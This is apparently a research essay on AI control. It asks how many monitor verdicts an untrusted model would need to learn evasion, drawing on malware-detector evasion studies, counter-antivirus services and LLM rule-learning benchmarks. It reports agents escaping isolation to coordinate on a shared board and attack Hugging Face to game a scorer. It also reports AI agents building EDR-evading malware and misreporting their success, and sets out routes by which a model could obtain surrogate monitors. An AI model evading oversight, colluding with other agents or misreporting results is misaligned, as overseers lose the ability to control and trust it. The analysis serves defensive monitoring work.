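McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues published *REPLICANT* in August 2026 and describe it as the largest study so far of evasion against Android malware detectors. They used reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards) to train a program to alter malware so that a detector would label it harmless. The program could query the detector up to twenty times for each piece of malware and saw only the label. On average across seven detectors, it succeeded 78.8% of the time and used 7.4 queries.

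The figure of twenty queries counts only those sent to the real detector. Before the program was tested against any of these detectors, it had practised on a surrogate, a detector that the researchers had trained on separate data. It practised for 50 rounds of 500 runs, or 25,000 runs, and a run could include several attempts. This practice is needed only once, after which the program can be used on any amount of new malware, so the number of practice runs per piece of malware can become small.

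The attack usually worked even when the surrogate was not a close copy of the target. McFadden and colleagues tested 1,764 pairings of surrogate and target. When the two were of the same type and used the same description of apps, the success rate was 96.6%, with an average of 3.6 queries. When they differed in type, description of apps and year of training data, the success rate was 73.0%, with an average of 8.5 queries.

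The researchers also tested directly how much the verdicts contributed. They took malware that had got past the surrogate and submitted it to the real detector once, with no chance to react to the verdict. This blind success rate was 43.3%. Up to twenty verdicts raised it to 78.8%, which is less than a doubling. By the counting argument behind Głuch and Urbanke's floor, a single well-chosen query could in principle produce a gain that large.

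In the final test, the program moved on to its next attempt after a rejection and stopped after an acceptance, and it used the verdicts for nothing else. Nearly everything it knew about evading detectors came from practice, and the feedback mostly gave it more tries. More tries help a lot against a weak detector. A version that picked its changes at random still succeeded 59.4% of the time within twenty queries.

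Many of these detectors were weak. Those trained on data from 2021 missed about 64% of the next year's malware before anyone tried to evade them, and the researchers ran their tests on malware that every detector had caught. The results for the toughest of the seven are a better measure of what preparation can add. With a matching surrogate, random choices got past that detector 16.8% of the time, and the trained program got past it 90.2% of the time. With the worst-matched surrogates, the blind success rate was 4.2%, and feedback raised it to 41.1%.

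McFadden and colleagues then used their program to strengthen the detectors. Over fifteen rounds, they collected the malware that got through, added it to the training data and retrained. They tested the retrained detectors against two attackers that could see the detectors' internal scores and query them without limit. The attackers' average success rates fell to 9.9% and 16.3%. When they retrained on malware from an older evasion method instead, the rates were still 62.4% and 35.6%.

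Retraining made the detectors somewhat worse at ordinary work at first. It lowered their F1 score, which combines how much malware they catch with how often their alarms are right, from 80.4 to 74.8 in the first month. Over three years, however, the retrained detectors did slightly better than the originals.

Retrained detectors had a more serious weakness against changes that the retraining had not covered. When researchers retrained detectors using only half of the possible changes, an attacker limited to that half had a success rate of 8.7%, but the rate rose to 91.3% when the attacker could use all of them. Detectors retrained every month on new malware and new evasions kept the success rate below 1% for three years, but the attackers in that test never updated their approach.

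### Commercial antivirus: finding the bytes that matter

*Breaking the Black Box* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, September 2026) examined eleven antivirus products, ten of them commercial, to find which bytes of a malicious file each product's verdict depended on. The products returned only "malicious" or "harmless", and the files were at most 1 MB.

Finding one such byte took 19.2 queries on average. A 1 MB file has about a million bytes, and finding one position among a million takes twenty yes-or-no answers. An average of 19.2 is what one would expect if a typical file had about 600,000 bytes, so the researchers were very close to the theoretical minimum and got nearly one bit of information from each verdict. In the Codex snapshot, a verdict provided about 0.08 bits.

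Yang and colleagues could learn a lot from each answer because the products' verdicts depended on few bytes, fewer than 20 in 93% of the files. Finding all the decisive bytes in a file took 66.5 queries on average. One of the products, ClamAV, is open source, so they could compare their findings with its detection rules. Where they could recover the rule's location, the bytes they had found overlapped with it in 97% of files.

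Knowing a decisive byte in one file is different from being able to evade the product. The researchers then trained a surrogate of each product on the decisive bytes they had found. When the surrogate supplied the feedback, malware from a separate test set got past the real products 83.8% of the time. This is closer to reliable evasion than any result in the image studies, but it took many more queries. At 66.5 queries for each of the roughly 100,000 malicious files in the training set, the total is about 6.7 million per product. Nobody has shown that so many were necessary. But scanning was quick, at about two seconds for all the queries on one file, and the products ran with no query limit.

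The knowledge was also still useful seven months later, when the researchers retested the seven products they could still test. The surrogates' agreement with the products had fallen only from 97.5% of files to 95.9%. Altered files that had evaded the earlier versions did so less often, but only by about 7 percentage points. The largest fall was 16 points, for Windows Defender. These changes are surprisingly small given that antivirus companies update their products constantly, which suggests that the companies mostly add new rules and keep the old ones.

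The study covered only scans of files at rest. Commercial products also monitor what a program does when it runs and check suspicious files with the company's servers, and either check might have caught malware that the scan missed.

### The counts side by side

All the experiments in this table used label-only feedback.

| Study | Detector | Feedback | Queries | Success rate | What counted as success |
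|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debenedetti and colleagues, on the 2017 method | Image classifiers | Label only | Over 100,000 | "Reliably", with no figure | New label after a small change |
| Debenedetti and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Label only | 328 to 9,731 | About 50% | New label, change within a set limit |
| Liu and colleagues | ResNet-50 | Label only | 20; 100; 1,000 | 39.5%; 66%; 97.5% | New label, somewhat looser limit |
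| Liu and colleagues | Four commercial labelling services | Label only | 19 to 20 on average | 75% to 100% | New label, same limit |
| Liu and colleagues | Hardened image classifiers | Label only | Up to 1,000 | 21% to 50.5% | New label within a set limit |
| Guo and colleagues | BERT | Label only | 50 (short texts); 200 (long) | 90.7%; 97.1% | New label, even if the meaning changed |
| Guo and colleagues | GPT-4o | Label only | 50 (short texts); 200 (long) | 71.7%; 50.7% | New label, even if the meaning changed |
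| McFadden and colleagues | Seven Android malware detectors | Label only, after practice on a surrogate | Up to 20, average 7.4 | 78.8% | Malware labelled harmless |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven antivirus products | Label only | 19.2 per byte, 66.5 per file | No rate given | Finding the decisive bytes |
| Yang and colleagues | Eleven antivirus products | Label only, then a surrogate | About 6.7 million per product, for training | 83.8% | New malware labelled harmless |

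### Why the counts differ

Query counts differ most between attacks that succeed once and attacks that keep working on new cases. The 39 queries for ResNet-50 produce one altered picture, and the next picture needs its own queries. The two malware studies produced methods that also worked on new cases, but both needed far more preparation. One used 25,000 practice runs to reach a blind success rate of 43%, and the other used millions of queries to reach 84%. The studies used different detectors and methods, so the two results don't show how the success rate changes with more preparation. The figure of "about twenty queries" to evade a detector covers only one success by an attacker who has already prepared.

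The type of detector matters about as much. If an antivirus rule depends on a few bytes in one place, an attacker can find them efficiently with a search that halves the possibilities with each answer. An image classifier uses the whole picture, so each answer reveals less. But its classes lie close together, and a small change in almost any suitable direction is often enough to change the result. Hardening removes many of these easy cases, which is why the hardened classifiers still withstood the attack on at least half of the pictures after 1,000 queries.

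How much the type of feedback matters is less clear. Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025), in *How stealthy is stealthy?*, write that methods that see only labels are generally less efficient than those that see confidence scores, and that commercial image services often disclose such scores. But in the experiments by Guo and colleagues, two methods that saw BERT's scores succeeded on only 14% and 33% of short reviews within 50 queries, compared with 91% for the label-only methods. These success rates aren't quite comparable, because the methods with scores generally kept closer to the original wording, which is a stricter goal. The results fit the theoretical finding that comparisons can be nearly as useful as scores, but they don't test it.

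Published query counts, like the theoretical ceilings, can fall as methods improve. Better methods alone cut the count from 263 to 39 on the same classifier under the same limit.

### What doesn't carry over to a monitor that judges meaning

In the image experiments, an altered picture of a dog is still a picture of a dog. But if an untrusted model changes a harmful program until the monitor accepts it, the change may have removed the harm, in which case the monitor was right to accept it. The volunteers' judgments of the altered film reviews show how much this can matter even for a simple task. Any count of the queries needed to evade a monitor would need the same kind of check on what each accepted action did.

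The malware studies come closer, since altered malware also has to keep working. McFadden and colleagues allowed only changes designed to preserve a program's behaviour. Yang and colleagues checked 48 altered files and found that 92% still behaved as before. But the detectors in both studies judged a program's form rather than its purpose, so a change of form could alter the verdict without changing the purpose. Such changes wouldn't help against a monitor that really did judge purpose. It is an open question how far language models do this. GPT-4o's results suggest that models that read better are harder to fool, but half of the long reviews still fooled it within 200 queries, on a task that most people find easy.

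The antivirus figure of 19.2 queries probably transfers least to AI monitors, because it depends on a particular byte deciding the verdict and on the detector giving the same answer each time. A language model that reviews a whole action may not base its verdict on any one detail, or it may have such a weakness that nobody has noticed, such as a phrase that always leads it to approve the action.

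The results on retraining apply better to AI monitors, and they are discouraging. Retraining protected the Android detectors against the changes it covered but did little against the rest. The possible changes came from a fixed list of a few thousand. An AI agent that can write any program isn't limited to such a list, so a developer can't expect to cover all its options in advance.

Finally, the researchers could query whenever they wanted and could use nearly identical inputs. An agent at work gets a verdict only when one of its actions goes to review, so at the rate in the Codex snapshot, even twenty verdicts would take about 280 actions.

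## What does the history of malware detection show about learning from verdicts?

An agent that has to take about 280 actions to see twenty verdicts is in a much worse position to learn from them than most malware authors have been. Antivirus products have judged programs since the 1980s, and for much of that time an attacker could get any number of verdicts for almost nothing. The products improved enormously, but an attacker's ability to learn from them depended at least as much on who else could see the verdicts and what the attacker lost when a program was rejected.

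### No perfect detector

In *Computer Viruses*, Cohen (1987) defined a virus as a program that can spread by inserting copies of itself into other programs, even if the copies differ from the original. He then proved that no detector can correctly sort every program into viruses and non-viruses.

*Cure of Computer Viruses*, on Cohen's website, begins the proof by supposing that a perfect detector exists. Someone could then write a program that runs the detector on itself and does the opposite of what the verdict implies. The program infects files if the detector calls it harmless and infects nothing if the detector calls it a virus, so the detector is wrong either way. Cohen found that watching a program while it runs doesn't solve the problem.

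This imaginary program needs only one query, which it can make because it has access to the detector. Every detector, even a secret one, gets some program wrong, but nobody could write this particular program without a way to consult the detector.

The proof also doesn't establish how often a detector must err. A detector might be wrong about one program in a trillion, or it might reject every program and so never miss a virus. Evans (2017), in *On the Impossibility of Virus Detection*, concludes that "impossible doesn't mean hopeless" and that defenders should aim for methods that work well even if none can be perfect.

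Cohen concluded that the only provably safe policy was isolation, which keeps out all programs and data from elsewhere, but he thought it would be unacceptable to anyone who wanted to benefit from other people's work. The sandbox around a coding agent is a milder form of isolation with the same drawback, so when the agent needs a new software library, a monitor has to review the request.

### Scanners that anyone could buy

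The first antivirus programs were much simpler than the detector in Cohen's proof. *Computer Virus—Antivirus Coevolution* (Nachenberg, 1997) describes how researchers took each new virus apart and picked out a *signature*, a sequence of bytes unique to the virus and present in every copy. The programs then searched users' files for these signatures.

Virus authors could buy these scanners. At home, they could scan a new virus, change it and scan it again until the scanner no longer flagged it, and the vendor never heard about the failed attempts. One purchase gave them unlimited verdicts, and each time a virus was flagged, they lost only the time it took to try again.

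Around 1990, some virus writers automated the changes with *polymorphic* viruses, which look different in each file they infect. Kaspersky's *Year 1990* names the Chameleon family as the first and says it made the antivirus programs of the day useless. The Christian Science Monitor's *New Computer Viruses*, a 1992 news report, instead names Flip, which appeared in July 1990, as the first. According to Nachenberg, the more complex polymorphic viruses could take "billions of billions of billions" of forms. This came close to reliable evasion of scanners that matched only fixed signatures, because they would pass new copies that nobody had tested.

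Defenders caught up, but their detection became less accurate. Computer Knowledge's *1990 The Game Gets More Complex* reports that false alarms increased, because a rule loose enough to match so many forms of a virus was more likely to match a harmless file. In 1992, a virus writer known as Dark Avenger released the Mutation Engine, which let other people make their own viruses polymorphic. According to Computer Knowledge's *1992 Michelangelo*, the better companies quickly shipped a detector that found 90% to 99% of infected files, and later one that found them all.

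*Hunting for Metamorphic* describes tests by the virus researcher Vesselin Bontchev in which most scanners missed some files infected through the Mutation Engine, occasionally as many as 10%. If a user cleans up only the files that the scanner detects, the virus keeps spreading from the ones it missed. Eventually every file on the computer could be infected without the scanner detecting any of them. This can happen without anyone studying the scanner's verdicts, because removing the infections it detects leaves only those it misses.

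The more general answer was to run a suspect program inside a simulated computer, where it could do no damage, and wait for the virus to reveal itself. Nachenberg writes that this cut the time to update a scanner for a new polymorphic virus from days or months to minutes or hours. Developers also had to choose how long to run each program. Five minutes would have been enough to catch almost all polymorphic viruses, but no ordinary user would have tolerated the wait.

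### What the verdicts gave away

Verdicts did not become harder to get as scanners improved. In *Testing Malware Detectors*, Christodorescu and Jha (2004) bought commercial scanners, as an attacker could, and examined how well they handled altered versions of known malware and whether an attacker could use the verdicts alone to work out what a scanner was looking for.

Christodorescu and Jha tested products from Symantec, McAfee and Sophos. They found that resilience varied by product but called it "very poor" overall, and they called the state of the art "dismal". They also recovered the signatures that the scanners used to detect several pieces of malware. Their method stayed efficient even for large programs, as did Yang and colleagues' 2026 search for decisive bytes.

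The standard tests of the time wouldn't have revealed the weakness. Certification laboratories required a scanner to catch every virus known to be spreading, and at least 90% of those that existed only in collections. The tests used the viruses as researchers had found them, so a scanner could get full marks and still miss a slightly altered copy. A developer who measures an AI monitor's miss rate on a fixed set of examples could overlook the same weakness.

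Christodorescu and Jha argued that the "stealth" of a detection method matters because an attacker who knows the method can target its weaknesses. Antivirus companies could do little to keep their methods secret while selling their detectors to the public. According to SC Magazine, attackers began routinely testing new malware against the leading products before releasing it, and could produce undetected variants faster than vendors could issue signatures.

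Attackers could also have learned from product reviews, which publish verdicts. Virus Bulletin's *Repercussions of dynamic testing* (2008) considered how much malware authors might learn from each kind of test. It judged the risk very low for tests of how quickly vendors responded to new threats, because the published results were general and seldom referred to specific samples.

### One bypass for most malware

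Cylance, a company owned by BlackBerry, sold a newer kind of product in which a neural network judged whether a program was malicious. On 18 July 2019 the Australian security firm Skylight Cyber published what it called a universal bypass, a single kind of change that made the product accept most of the malware altered in this way.

People disagreed about how often the bypass worked. Skylight said it worked for all ten of the leading malware programs of May 2019 and almost 90% of a set of 384, according to SC Media's *Researchers bypass Cylance’s AI-based AV solution*. CERT Coordination Center's *Cylance Antivirus Products Susceptible to Concatenation Bypass* (2019), an official vulnerability notice, puts the reported rate at about 85% and the rate in Cylance's own tests at 50%. BlackBerry (2019) denied that the bypass was universal and said it affected one anti-malware component in certain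 circumstances.

Even 50% is a high rate for a discovery that an attacker could reuse on new malware. The image experiments required a new search for each picture, whereas here one search was enough for all later uses. The CERT Coordination Center thought that even unsophisticated attackers could use the discovery.

Cylance seems to have had no warning. Loeb (2019), in *Skylight Says Cylance Can Be Bypassed; Cylance Says, 'Not So Fast, There!'*, criticised Skylight for publishing without telling Cylance first, and Cylance said in its own statement that it found out on the day of publication. So Cylance had not recognised any sign of the research that led to the bypass, however many verdicts that research took.

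BlackBerry responded quickly. By 21 July, it had fixed the part of the product that scored files on the company's servers, and it planned to update the software on customers' machines over the next few days. The CERT Coordination Center expected the patch to stop the published bypass and make similar ones harder to find. But it doubted that the patch had removed the underlying weakness, and advised customers to check files at other points too, such as the e-mail server.

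### The market for hidden verdicts

An attacker who wants to know how thirty antivirus products would classify a file can buy them all or use a website that already runs them. VirusTotal, the best-known legitimate site, offers free basic scans, but as heise online's *Operation Endgame* explains, it stores every file. Legitimate scanning services also share the files they receive with antivirus companies and tell users that they do. An attacker who tests malware on such a site therefore risks giving defenders a sample before the attack begins, and each further test may give them another.

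Scan4You, which Ruslans Bondars and Jurijs Martisevs ran from 2009 to 2017, sold verdicts without reporting the results to antivirus companies. *United States v. Ruslans Bondars* (Diaz, 2020), the US appeals court opinion upholding Bondars's conviction, described this anonymity as the service's key feature.

Scan4You's verdicts were cheap. Trend Micro's *The Rise and Fall of Scan4You* lists prices of 15 cents for one scan or $30 a month for 100,000 scans. The Daily Beast's *Russian Pleads Guilty to Aiding Massive Hacks in U.S* reports that each scan checked the file against 30 security products. A single scan therefore cost half a cent per verdict, and a dollar bought subscribers 100,000 verdicts if their scans covered the same 30 products. The twenty queries that McFadden and colleagues allowed for each piece of malware would have cost three dollars as single scans and less than a cent at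 the subscription rate.

Court documents from the prosecutions describe Scan4You's customers in unusual detail. Martisevs agreed to a statement that the service had thousands of users and scanned millions of malicious files. One customer used it while developing a program that records what people type. The Register's *Russian anti-antivirus security tester pleads guilty to certifying attack code* (2018) reports that more than 3,000 people bought that program and that it was thought to have infected over 16,000 computers. The developer of Citadel, a toolkit for stealing from bank accounts, connected Scan4You to the toolkit so that its users could scan malware without visiting the site. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Operator of Counter Antivirus Service “Scan4you” Sentenced to 14 Years in Prison*, Citadel infected over 11 million computers and caused more than $500 million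 in losses.

An attack by another customer provides something close to a real query count. Before breaching a national retailer in November 2013, the hackers submitted versions of their card-stealing program to Scan4You four times over two weeks. They deployed it on the weekend after Thanksgiving and stole about 40 million card numbers. The court papers didn't name the retailer, but the Los Angeles Times' *Hacker linked to Target data breach gets 14 years in prison* (2018) identified it as Target. The Justice Department put one retailer's costs from the intrusion at about $292 million.

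Four submissions to 30 products would have produced about 120 verdicts. This count shows that a serious attack may need very little testing at the end, which fits the malware experiments in which most of the work came before the first query to the real detector. It does not show that four rounds are enough to learn to evade a detector, because the hackers may have done most of their testing elsewhere or started with a program that few products recognised.

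The court put the total losses connected with Scan4You at $20.5 billion, far more than the Citadel and retail cases' combined total of about $800 million. The Justice Department's announcement doesn't break the figure down. The operators earned very little from selling verdicts, even though the verdicts were worth a great deal to some buyers. Trend Micro estimated the operators' income at up to $15,000 a month in 2013, and Martisevs agreed to hand over a little more than $125,000 in profits.

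### How hidden tests came to light

Scan4You only partly kept its promise. Trend Micro's *Counter Antivirus Service Scan4You Operators Convicted* explains that the operators had switched off the reports that Trend Micro's scanner would normally send about files. But the service also checked whether security companies had blocked particular web addresses, and those checks went to Trend Micro's servers, where the company watched them from 2012 until the service closed. Attackers usually checked their addresses just before a campaign, so Trend Micro could often block the addresses before the attack started.

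The operators had closed the obvious channel but missed another for years, which let one defender keep a partial record of tests their customers thought were private.

Police in Latvia arrested Bondars and Martisevs in 2017, and a US court later sentenced Bondars to 14 years in prison. Trend Micro expected their users to move to VirusCheckMate, the main surviving rival, but saw no significant growth in that service's address checks. The company inferred that most had given up public testing services. Some may have kept testing with their own copies of the products, which wouldn't have shown up in Trend Micro's data.

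The market survived in any case. On 27 May 2025 Dutch, Finnish and US authorities shut down AVCheck, which Dutch police described as one of the largest services of this kind. CyberScoop's *Top counter antivirus service disrupted in global takedown* (2025) reports that investigators made undercover purchases to confirm what the site was for. They seized four domains and a server, and linked e-mail addresses and other data to ransomware groups, which lock up victims' files and demand payment. Arghire's *Counter Antivirus Service AVCheck Shut Down by Law Enforcement* adds that they also took the user database and put up a fake login page to warn customers. The police now had records of tests that had been hidden from antivirus companies.

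### AI agents at the test bench

By 2026, attackers could hand much of the testing to AI. That June, Sophos' *Pointing a Cursor at evading detection* described an attacker who had used AI agents to help build malware and test it against products from Sophos, CrowdStrike and Microsoft that monitor activity on a computer as well as scanning its files. The attacker had set up separate virtual machines for testing, including one with no such product installed for comparison.

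One agent, running on Claude Opus 4.5, set the rules for the others. Another tested the malware, and the rest did supporting work such as writing documentation. People still reviewed the results and directed the next round. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actor Uses AI to Build EDR Evasion Tools*, the most important finding was that AI sped up this cycle of building and testing while humans continued to run it. Sophos linked the project to known ransomware and data theft, although the attacker called it security testing.

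The agents produced nearly 80 modules covering more than 70 techniques. They first reported a high failure rate. After several rounds, they reported that the modules got past the products almost every time, but the recorded test output didn't clearly support this, and Sophos couldn't explain the discrepancy. Sophos also didn't say how many tests the agents ran, so we can't tell how many verdicts they needed.

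The agents' reports are weak evidence of reliable evasion and better evidence of how easily a learner can misread its own results. An attacker who believes such a report may act too early and get caught. That would help the defender, but defenders shouldn't rely on it.

Sophos found out because one of the test machines was running its product under a customer's account and sent alerts about malicious files in a folder named "test". In 1990, a scanner on an attacker's own computer showed its verdicts only to the attacker, but this product also reported them to the vendor, so an attacker whose files were often detected would set off many alerts.

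### How defenders kept up

Across these cases, malware writers with a private copy of the detector faced no consequences when an attempt failed. Trend Micro's address checks and the Sophos alerts are exceptions because the testing left a trace.

Antivirus products stayed useful partly because companies could change the detector after a failure. Cylance began its repair within three days, and the simulated computers of the 1990s made it much faster to update detectors for new viruses. But Yang and colleagues' retest showed that updates don't necessarily make the attacker's knowledge obsolete.

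An antivirus company can also fix only the misses it knows about, so its updates depend on reports of missed malware. Eventually a missed virus damages somebody's computer, someone sends in a sample, and every customer gets the new rule. Services that share files with antivirus companies speed this up. In heise online's report, the malware expert Andreas Marx contrasts VirusTotal, which spreads knowledge about malware, with AVCheck, which helped malware stay undetected for as long as possible.

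Using several layers of defense limits the damage in the meantime. The CERT Coordination Center recommended this after the Cylance bypass, and Sophos gave much the same advice seven years later. A file that the scanner accepts may still fail a check on the network or be detected when it runs. An attacker who has tested against only one layer has learned little about the others, but the attacker in the Sophos case was testing against products that combine several.

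This history probably makes the defenders look somewhat more successful than they were. The public cases are those in which a vendor noticed something or the police made an arrest. An attacker who tested on a disconnected machine, and whose malware nobody traced back to that machine, would not appear in the record.

### A monitor that nobody can buy

An AI developer can run the monitor on its own servers and never give the untrusted model a copy. Antivirus companies gave up that option when they put their product on sale. The model can then get verdicts only by taking real actions, in an environment where the developer can record every one. This is the "stealth" that Christodorescu and Jha wanted, and a developer can achieve it with little effort.

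A private monitor is also easier to change. BlackBerry fixed the scoring on its own servers before it had updated its customers' machines. A developer whose monitor runs in one place can replace it in a single update, and the monitored model may not detect the change.

This privacy is easy to lose, however. Agents that write a developer's software might come across the monitor's code, its instructions or a test copy, and could use any of these as a surrogate. If the developer builds the monitor from a model that the agent can also consult, the agent has something close to a private copy from the start. Once a monitor is sold as part of a commercial product, customers can collect its verdicts and publish them, perhaps in documents used to train later models. Scan4You's operators had a strong motive to keep their tests secret and still overlooked one leak for years, so a developer shouldn't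 assume that it has closed every leak.

The developer can rely less on outside reports of missed attacks than an antivirus company can. Antivirus companies have millions of customers, who eventually notice stolen money or locked files. If an untrusted model gets a subtle act of sabotage past its monitor, there may be no outside victim to report it and no rival product to detect it. The developer would have to look for such misses itself, for example by having people re-examine a sample of the actions that the monitor accepted.

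## Would a capable model need fewer verdicts than a search algorithm?

With a private monitor, an untrusted model may see very few verdicts in any one task. Most published query counts come from search algorithms that started with no information about the detector's purpose. A frontier language model's training data covers security software, code review and AI monitoring. The model can form a hypothesis from a handful of examples, and a developer may be running thousands of copies of it. These advantages should reduce the number of verdicts it needs, but language models also have some well-documented weaknesses as learners.

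### What a model knows before the first verdict

General knowledge raises the blind success rate, which reduces Głuch and Urbanke's lower bound on queries, but it can save far more queries during the search. Nelson and colleagues' simpler method needs up to 1,400 queries for a detector with 100 features, but only 140 if the attacker knows which ten features matter.

*Failing to Falsify* (Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses number puzzles that show how much a language model can contribute to such a search. The model sees three whole numbers that obey a hidden rule, such as "all odd" or "the middle number is the largest". It can then test up to 45 other triples, and learns only whether each obeys the rule. The numbers run from −99 to 100, which gives eight million possible triples. An algorithm that treated every conceivable rule as equally likely would learn nothing from one triple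 about the next, so it would have to test them all.

Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro named the right rule in 73% of games and took about 11 turns on average when it succeeded. Eleven yes-or-no answers can separate at most 2,048 possibilities, so the model must have treated almost every other rule as implausible from the start. The success rate is slightly inflated because a game counted as a success if any of the model's guesses was right, even one it later abandoned.

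Prior knowledge can also mislead a model. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* found that these two models sometimes mistook an unfamiliar game for one they knew from training. Background knowledge therefore probably helps a model more against a monitor that resembles published designs than against an unusual one.

### Rules learned from a few examples

In *Can LLMs Play the Game of Science?*, a study for the AI company Hugging Face, Louapre (2026) tested 15 model set-ups on a version of the card game Eleusis. The player tries to work out a hidden rule by laying down one card at a time and learning whether the rule accepts it. Each set-up played 78 rounds, three for each of 26 rules, with at most 30 turns a round. GPT-5.2 Pro eventually solved 97% of its rounds, and GPT-5.2 solved 95%.

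The models lost one point out of 30 for each extra turn, so the average score of 25 for the rule "only spades" means that they typically needed about six cards. A program that had the full list of 26 rules and treated them as equally likely would need about five answers on average to identify the right one (log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7). The models had only the information that the rules were usually simple enough to put in one sentence, yet on an easy rule they came close to what an ideal search could do with the list.

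The models found rules based on familiar ideas more easily. They did better on "only face cards" than on "only aces, twos and threes", even though the two rules are about equally complex as code. They also had more trouble with rules that depended on rare events, such as "only aces", than with rules like "only even ranks", because aces seldom come up and most other cards bring the same rejection. A good monitor's mistakes would also be rare.

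How a model chooses its tests strongly affects whether it finds a hidden rule. *FALSIFYBENCH* (Bertolazzi, Tentori and Bernardi, 2026) gave 12 models 100 games of up to 20 turns, in which the rule was a category such as "animals" and the opening examples came from a narrower one, such as vertebrates. GPT-5.2-Chat found the category in 75% of games and GPT-5-Nano in 12%. Models that mostly proposed examples they expected to pass did much worse, because testing another vertebrate can't show that the rule covers all animals. Such examples made up 27% of GPT-5.2-Chat's tests and 66% to 82% of those by models without extended reasoning, the best of which solved 41% of games. An agent doing ordinary work is in much the same position as these weaker models, because it can predict nearly every verdict it gets.

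None of these studies ran a search algorithm on the same puzzles, so the comparison is indirect. The puzzles also had short, fixed rules designed to be discoverable. A monitor's purpose may be just as easy to guess, but guessing it wouldn't help an untrusted model, which would need to know where the monitor fails. Those failures may not follow a short rule, so success on card games probably overstates how quickly a model could find them.

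### How fast models are improving as learners

Results about what models can learn go out of date within months. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small games whose rules and goals the player has to work out without instructions. Chollet (2026) reported that people could solve all of the games and that frontier models scored below 1% as of March. By September, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, OpenAI's new model had scored 99.9%. In one set-up it needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer actions than models even after models learned to finish the games.

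Models' scores on a board game jumped in a similar way. For *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), Epoch AI had models play Earthborne Rangers up to 30 times in a row, with the rulebook and their own notes, and in July found almost no improvement. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, Epoch AI reports, frontier models have scored above the median person on average. In October, it added that Astra had achieved a perfect score on more than half its attempts by exploiting one overpowered card, which the benchmark now bans. It is unclear how much of this came from practice and how much from a better start. Either way, Astra didn't have to master the game once it had found a weakness it could exploit repeatedly, much as an attacker in the theory of Nelson and colleagues can evade a detector without learning its whole decision boundary.

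ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026) measured learning over longer periods. Five models worked for at least 12 hours on each of 134 tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields, about 38,000 hours in all, and got feedback as they went. Average performance followed the curve

S(t) = S_max / (1 + (t_mid / t)^β)

where *t* is the time spent, S_max is the highest score the curve approaches, t_mid is the time taken to reach half of it, and β sets how abruptly progress comes. The fit was nearly perfect for the average of all the tasks. From models released since September 2025, ByteDance's researchers estimate that the speed of learning doubles about every three months.

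Progress on single tasks was far less regular, with long plateaus, sudden breakthroughs and some reversals. Evading one monitor would be a single task, so this curve can't predict how long that would take. The models also received much richer feedback than a verdict. EdgeBench returned test results, scores and diagnostics, and ARC-AGI-3 shows the player how each move changes the game. Label-only feedback would presumably slow the same models, but neither study measured how much.

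### Agents that pool what they observe

Agents that share the verdicts they receive can see far more of them than any one agent would, but the total may overstate how much the group learns. If 1,200 agents all submitted the same action to a monitor that always gives the same verdict on a repeated action, they would learn no more from the 1,200 verdicts than from one.

The largest known case of agents pooling information without permission began at OpenAI in July 2026, through the shared internal service described earlier. The evaluation organisation METR sent two staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to investigate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on a cybersecurity benchmark and meant to keep them isolated. About 1,200 found a shared message board, and by 13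 July they had sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents joined an attack on Hugging Face.

METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the benchmark's automated scorer worked, and that this mattered more to them than stealing answers. Many had tasks that were accidentally impossible, and they wanted to get a passing score anyway. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly joined in.

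Besides pooling their observations, the agents divided the work, gave one another assignments and passed findings to newcomers. Some ran experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the others. METR judged that the group reached several milestones that even a very long-lived agent of similar ability probably wouldn't have reached alone. A developer can't rely on limiting how many verdicts each agent sees if the agents can communicate, and these agents found a way to communicate that the developer had not intended.

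The incident is much weaker evidence about monitors. The agents were studying a scorer that graded finished work, whereas a monitor judges each action as it happens. METR doesn't count the scorer's verdicts, and the agents may have seen none, since a run seems to have ended once the agent submitted its answer. The investigation did not cover how effective OpenAI's safeguards were. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unusually persistent research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, so other models might cooperate less.

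By 13 July the group had not found the general way past the scorer that it was looking for, despite all the messages and several days of work. METR couldn't tell how much of the coordination had helped and how much had been a distraction. Its account is also somewhat uncertain, because the investigators had only six days on site and relied heavily on AI agents to read about 1,300 very long transcripts. Those agents made errors that took some time to notice.

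### Forgetting, ambiguity and hasty conclusions

A model that remembers nothing between tasks starts each one at its blind success rate. At the rate in the Codex snapshot, 100 actions would produce about seven label-only verdicts, which can multiply the model's chance of success by at most 128. If such a model's blind success rate is below about 0.8%, it therefore cannot reach 99% success within a task that produces only seven verdicts. This protection disappears if the model can keep notes or read another agent's notes.

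However, notes may be a poor substitute for full memory. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra once with only the notes it chose to carry forward, and once with its hidden reasoning also preserved between requests. At the highest reasoning effort, it scored 62.7% with notes alone and 98.6% with its reasoning preserved. At low effort, the scores were 17.5% and 98.0%. EdgeBench likewise found that agents did better with one continuous run than with several independent restarts. Both results concern memory within a task, but they suggest that a developer can set an agent back considerably by clearing its context, even if some notes survive.

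A bare rejection also leaves the reason unknown. If any one of eight features of an action is equally likely to be the cause, a learner needs at least three more yes-or-no answers to identify it. Models often settle on the wrong explanation. In one round of Eleusis, the hidden rule was that ranks come in pairs. Claude Haiku 4.5 noticed the pairs but added conditions about suits and positions that fit the cards so far only by coincidence. ARC Prize similarly saw GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 recognize which action had caused a change but draw the wrong general rule from it.

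Models also tend to trust such theories too soon. In Louapre's study, when models said they were 80% confident in a rule, they were often right only about 20% of the time. *How Well Do LLMs Reason with Noisy Evidence?* (2026) had models question image-reading systems whose answers could be wrong. With a common method that alternates reasoning and action, every model stopped asking early. Prompting the models to track their uncertainty raised the average to between 3.6 and 5.3 questions, depending on the set of images, compared with 4.8 to 6.4 for people.

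Caution also uses up verdicts. GPT-5.2 Pro made almost no wrong guesses at Eleusis, but it kept playing for an average of 4.6 turns after it had found the right rule. To confirm that it could evade the monitor reliably, an untrusted model would have to wait far longer, until it had dozens of acceptances in a row.

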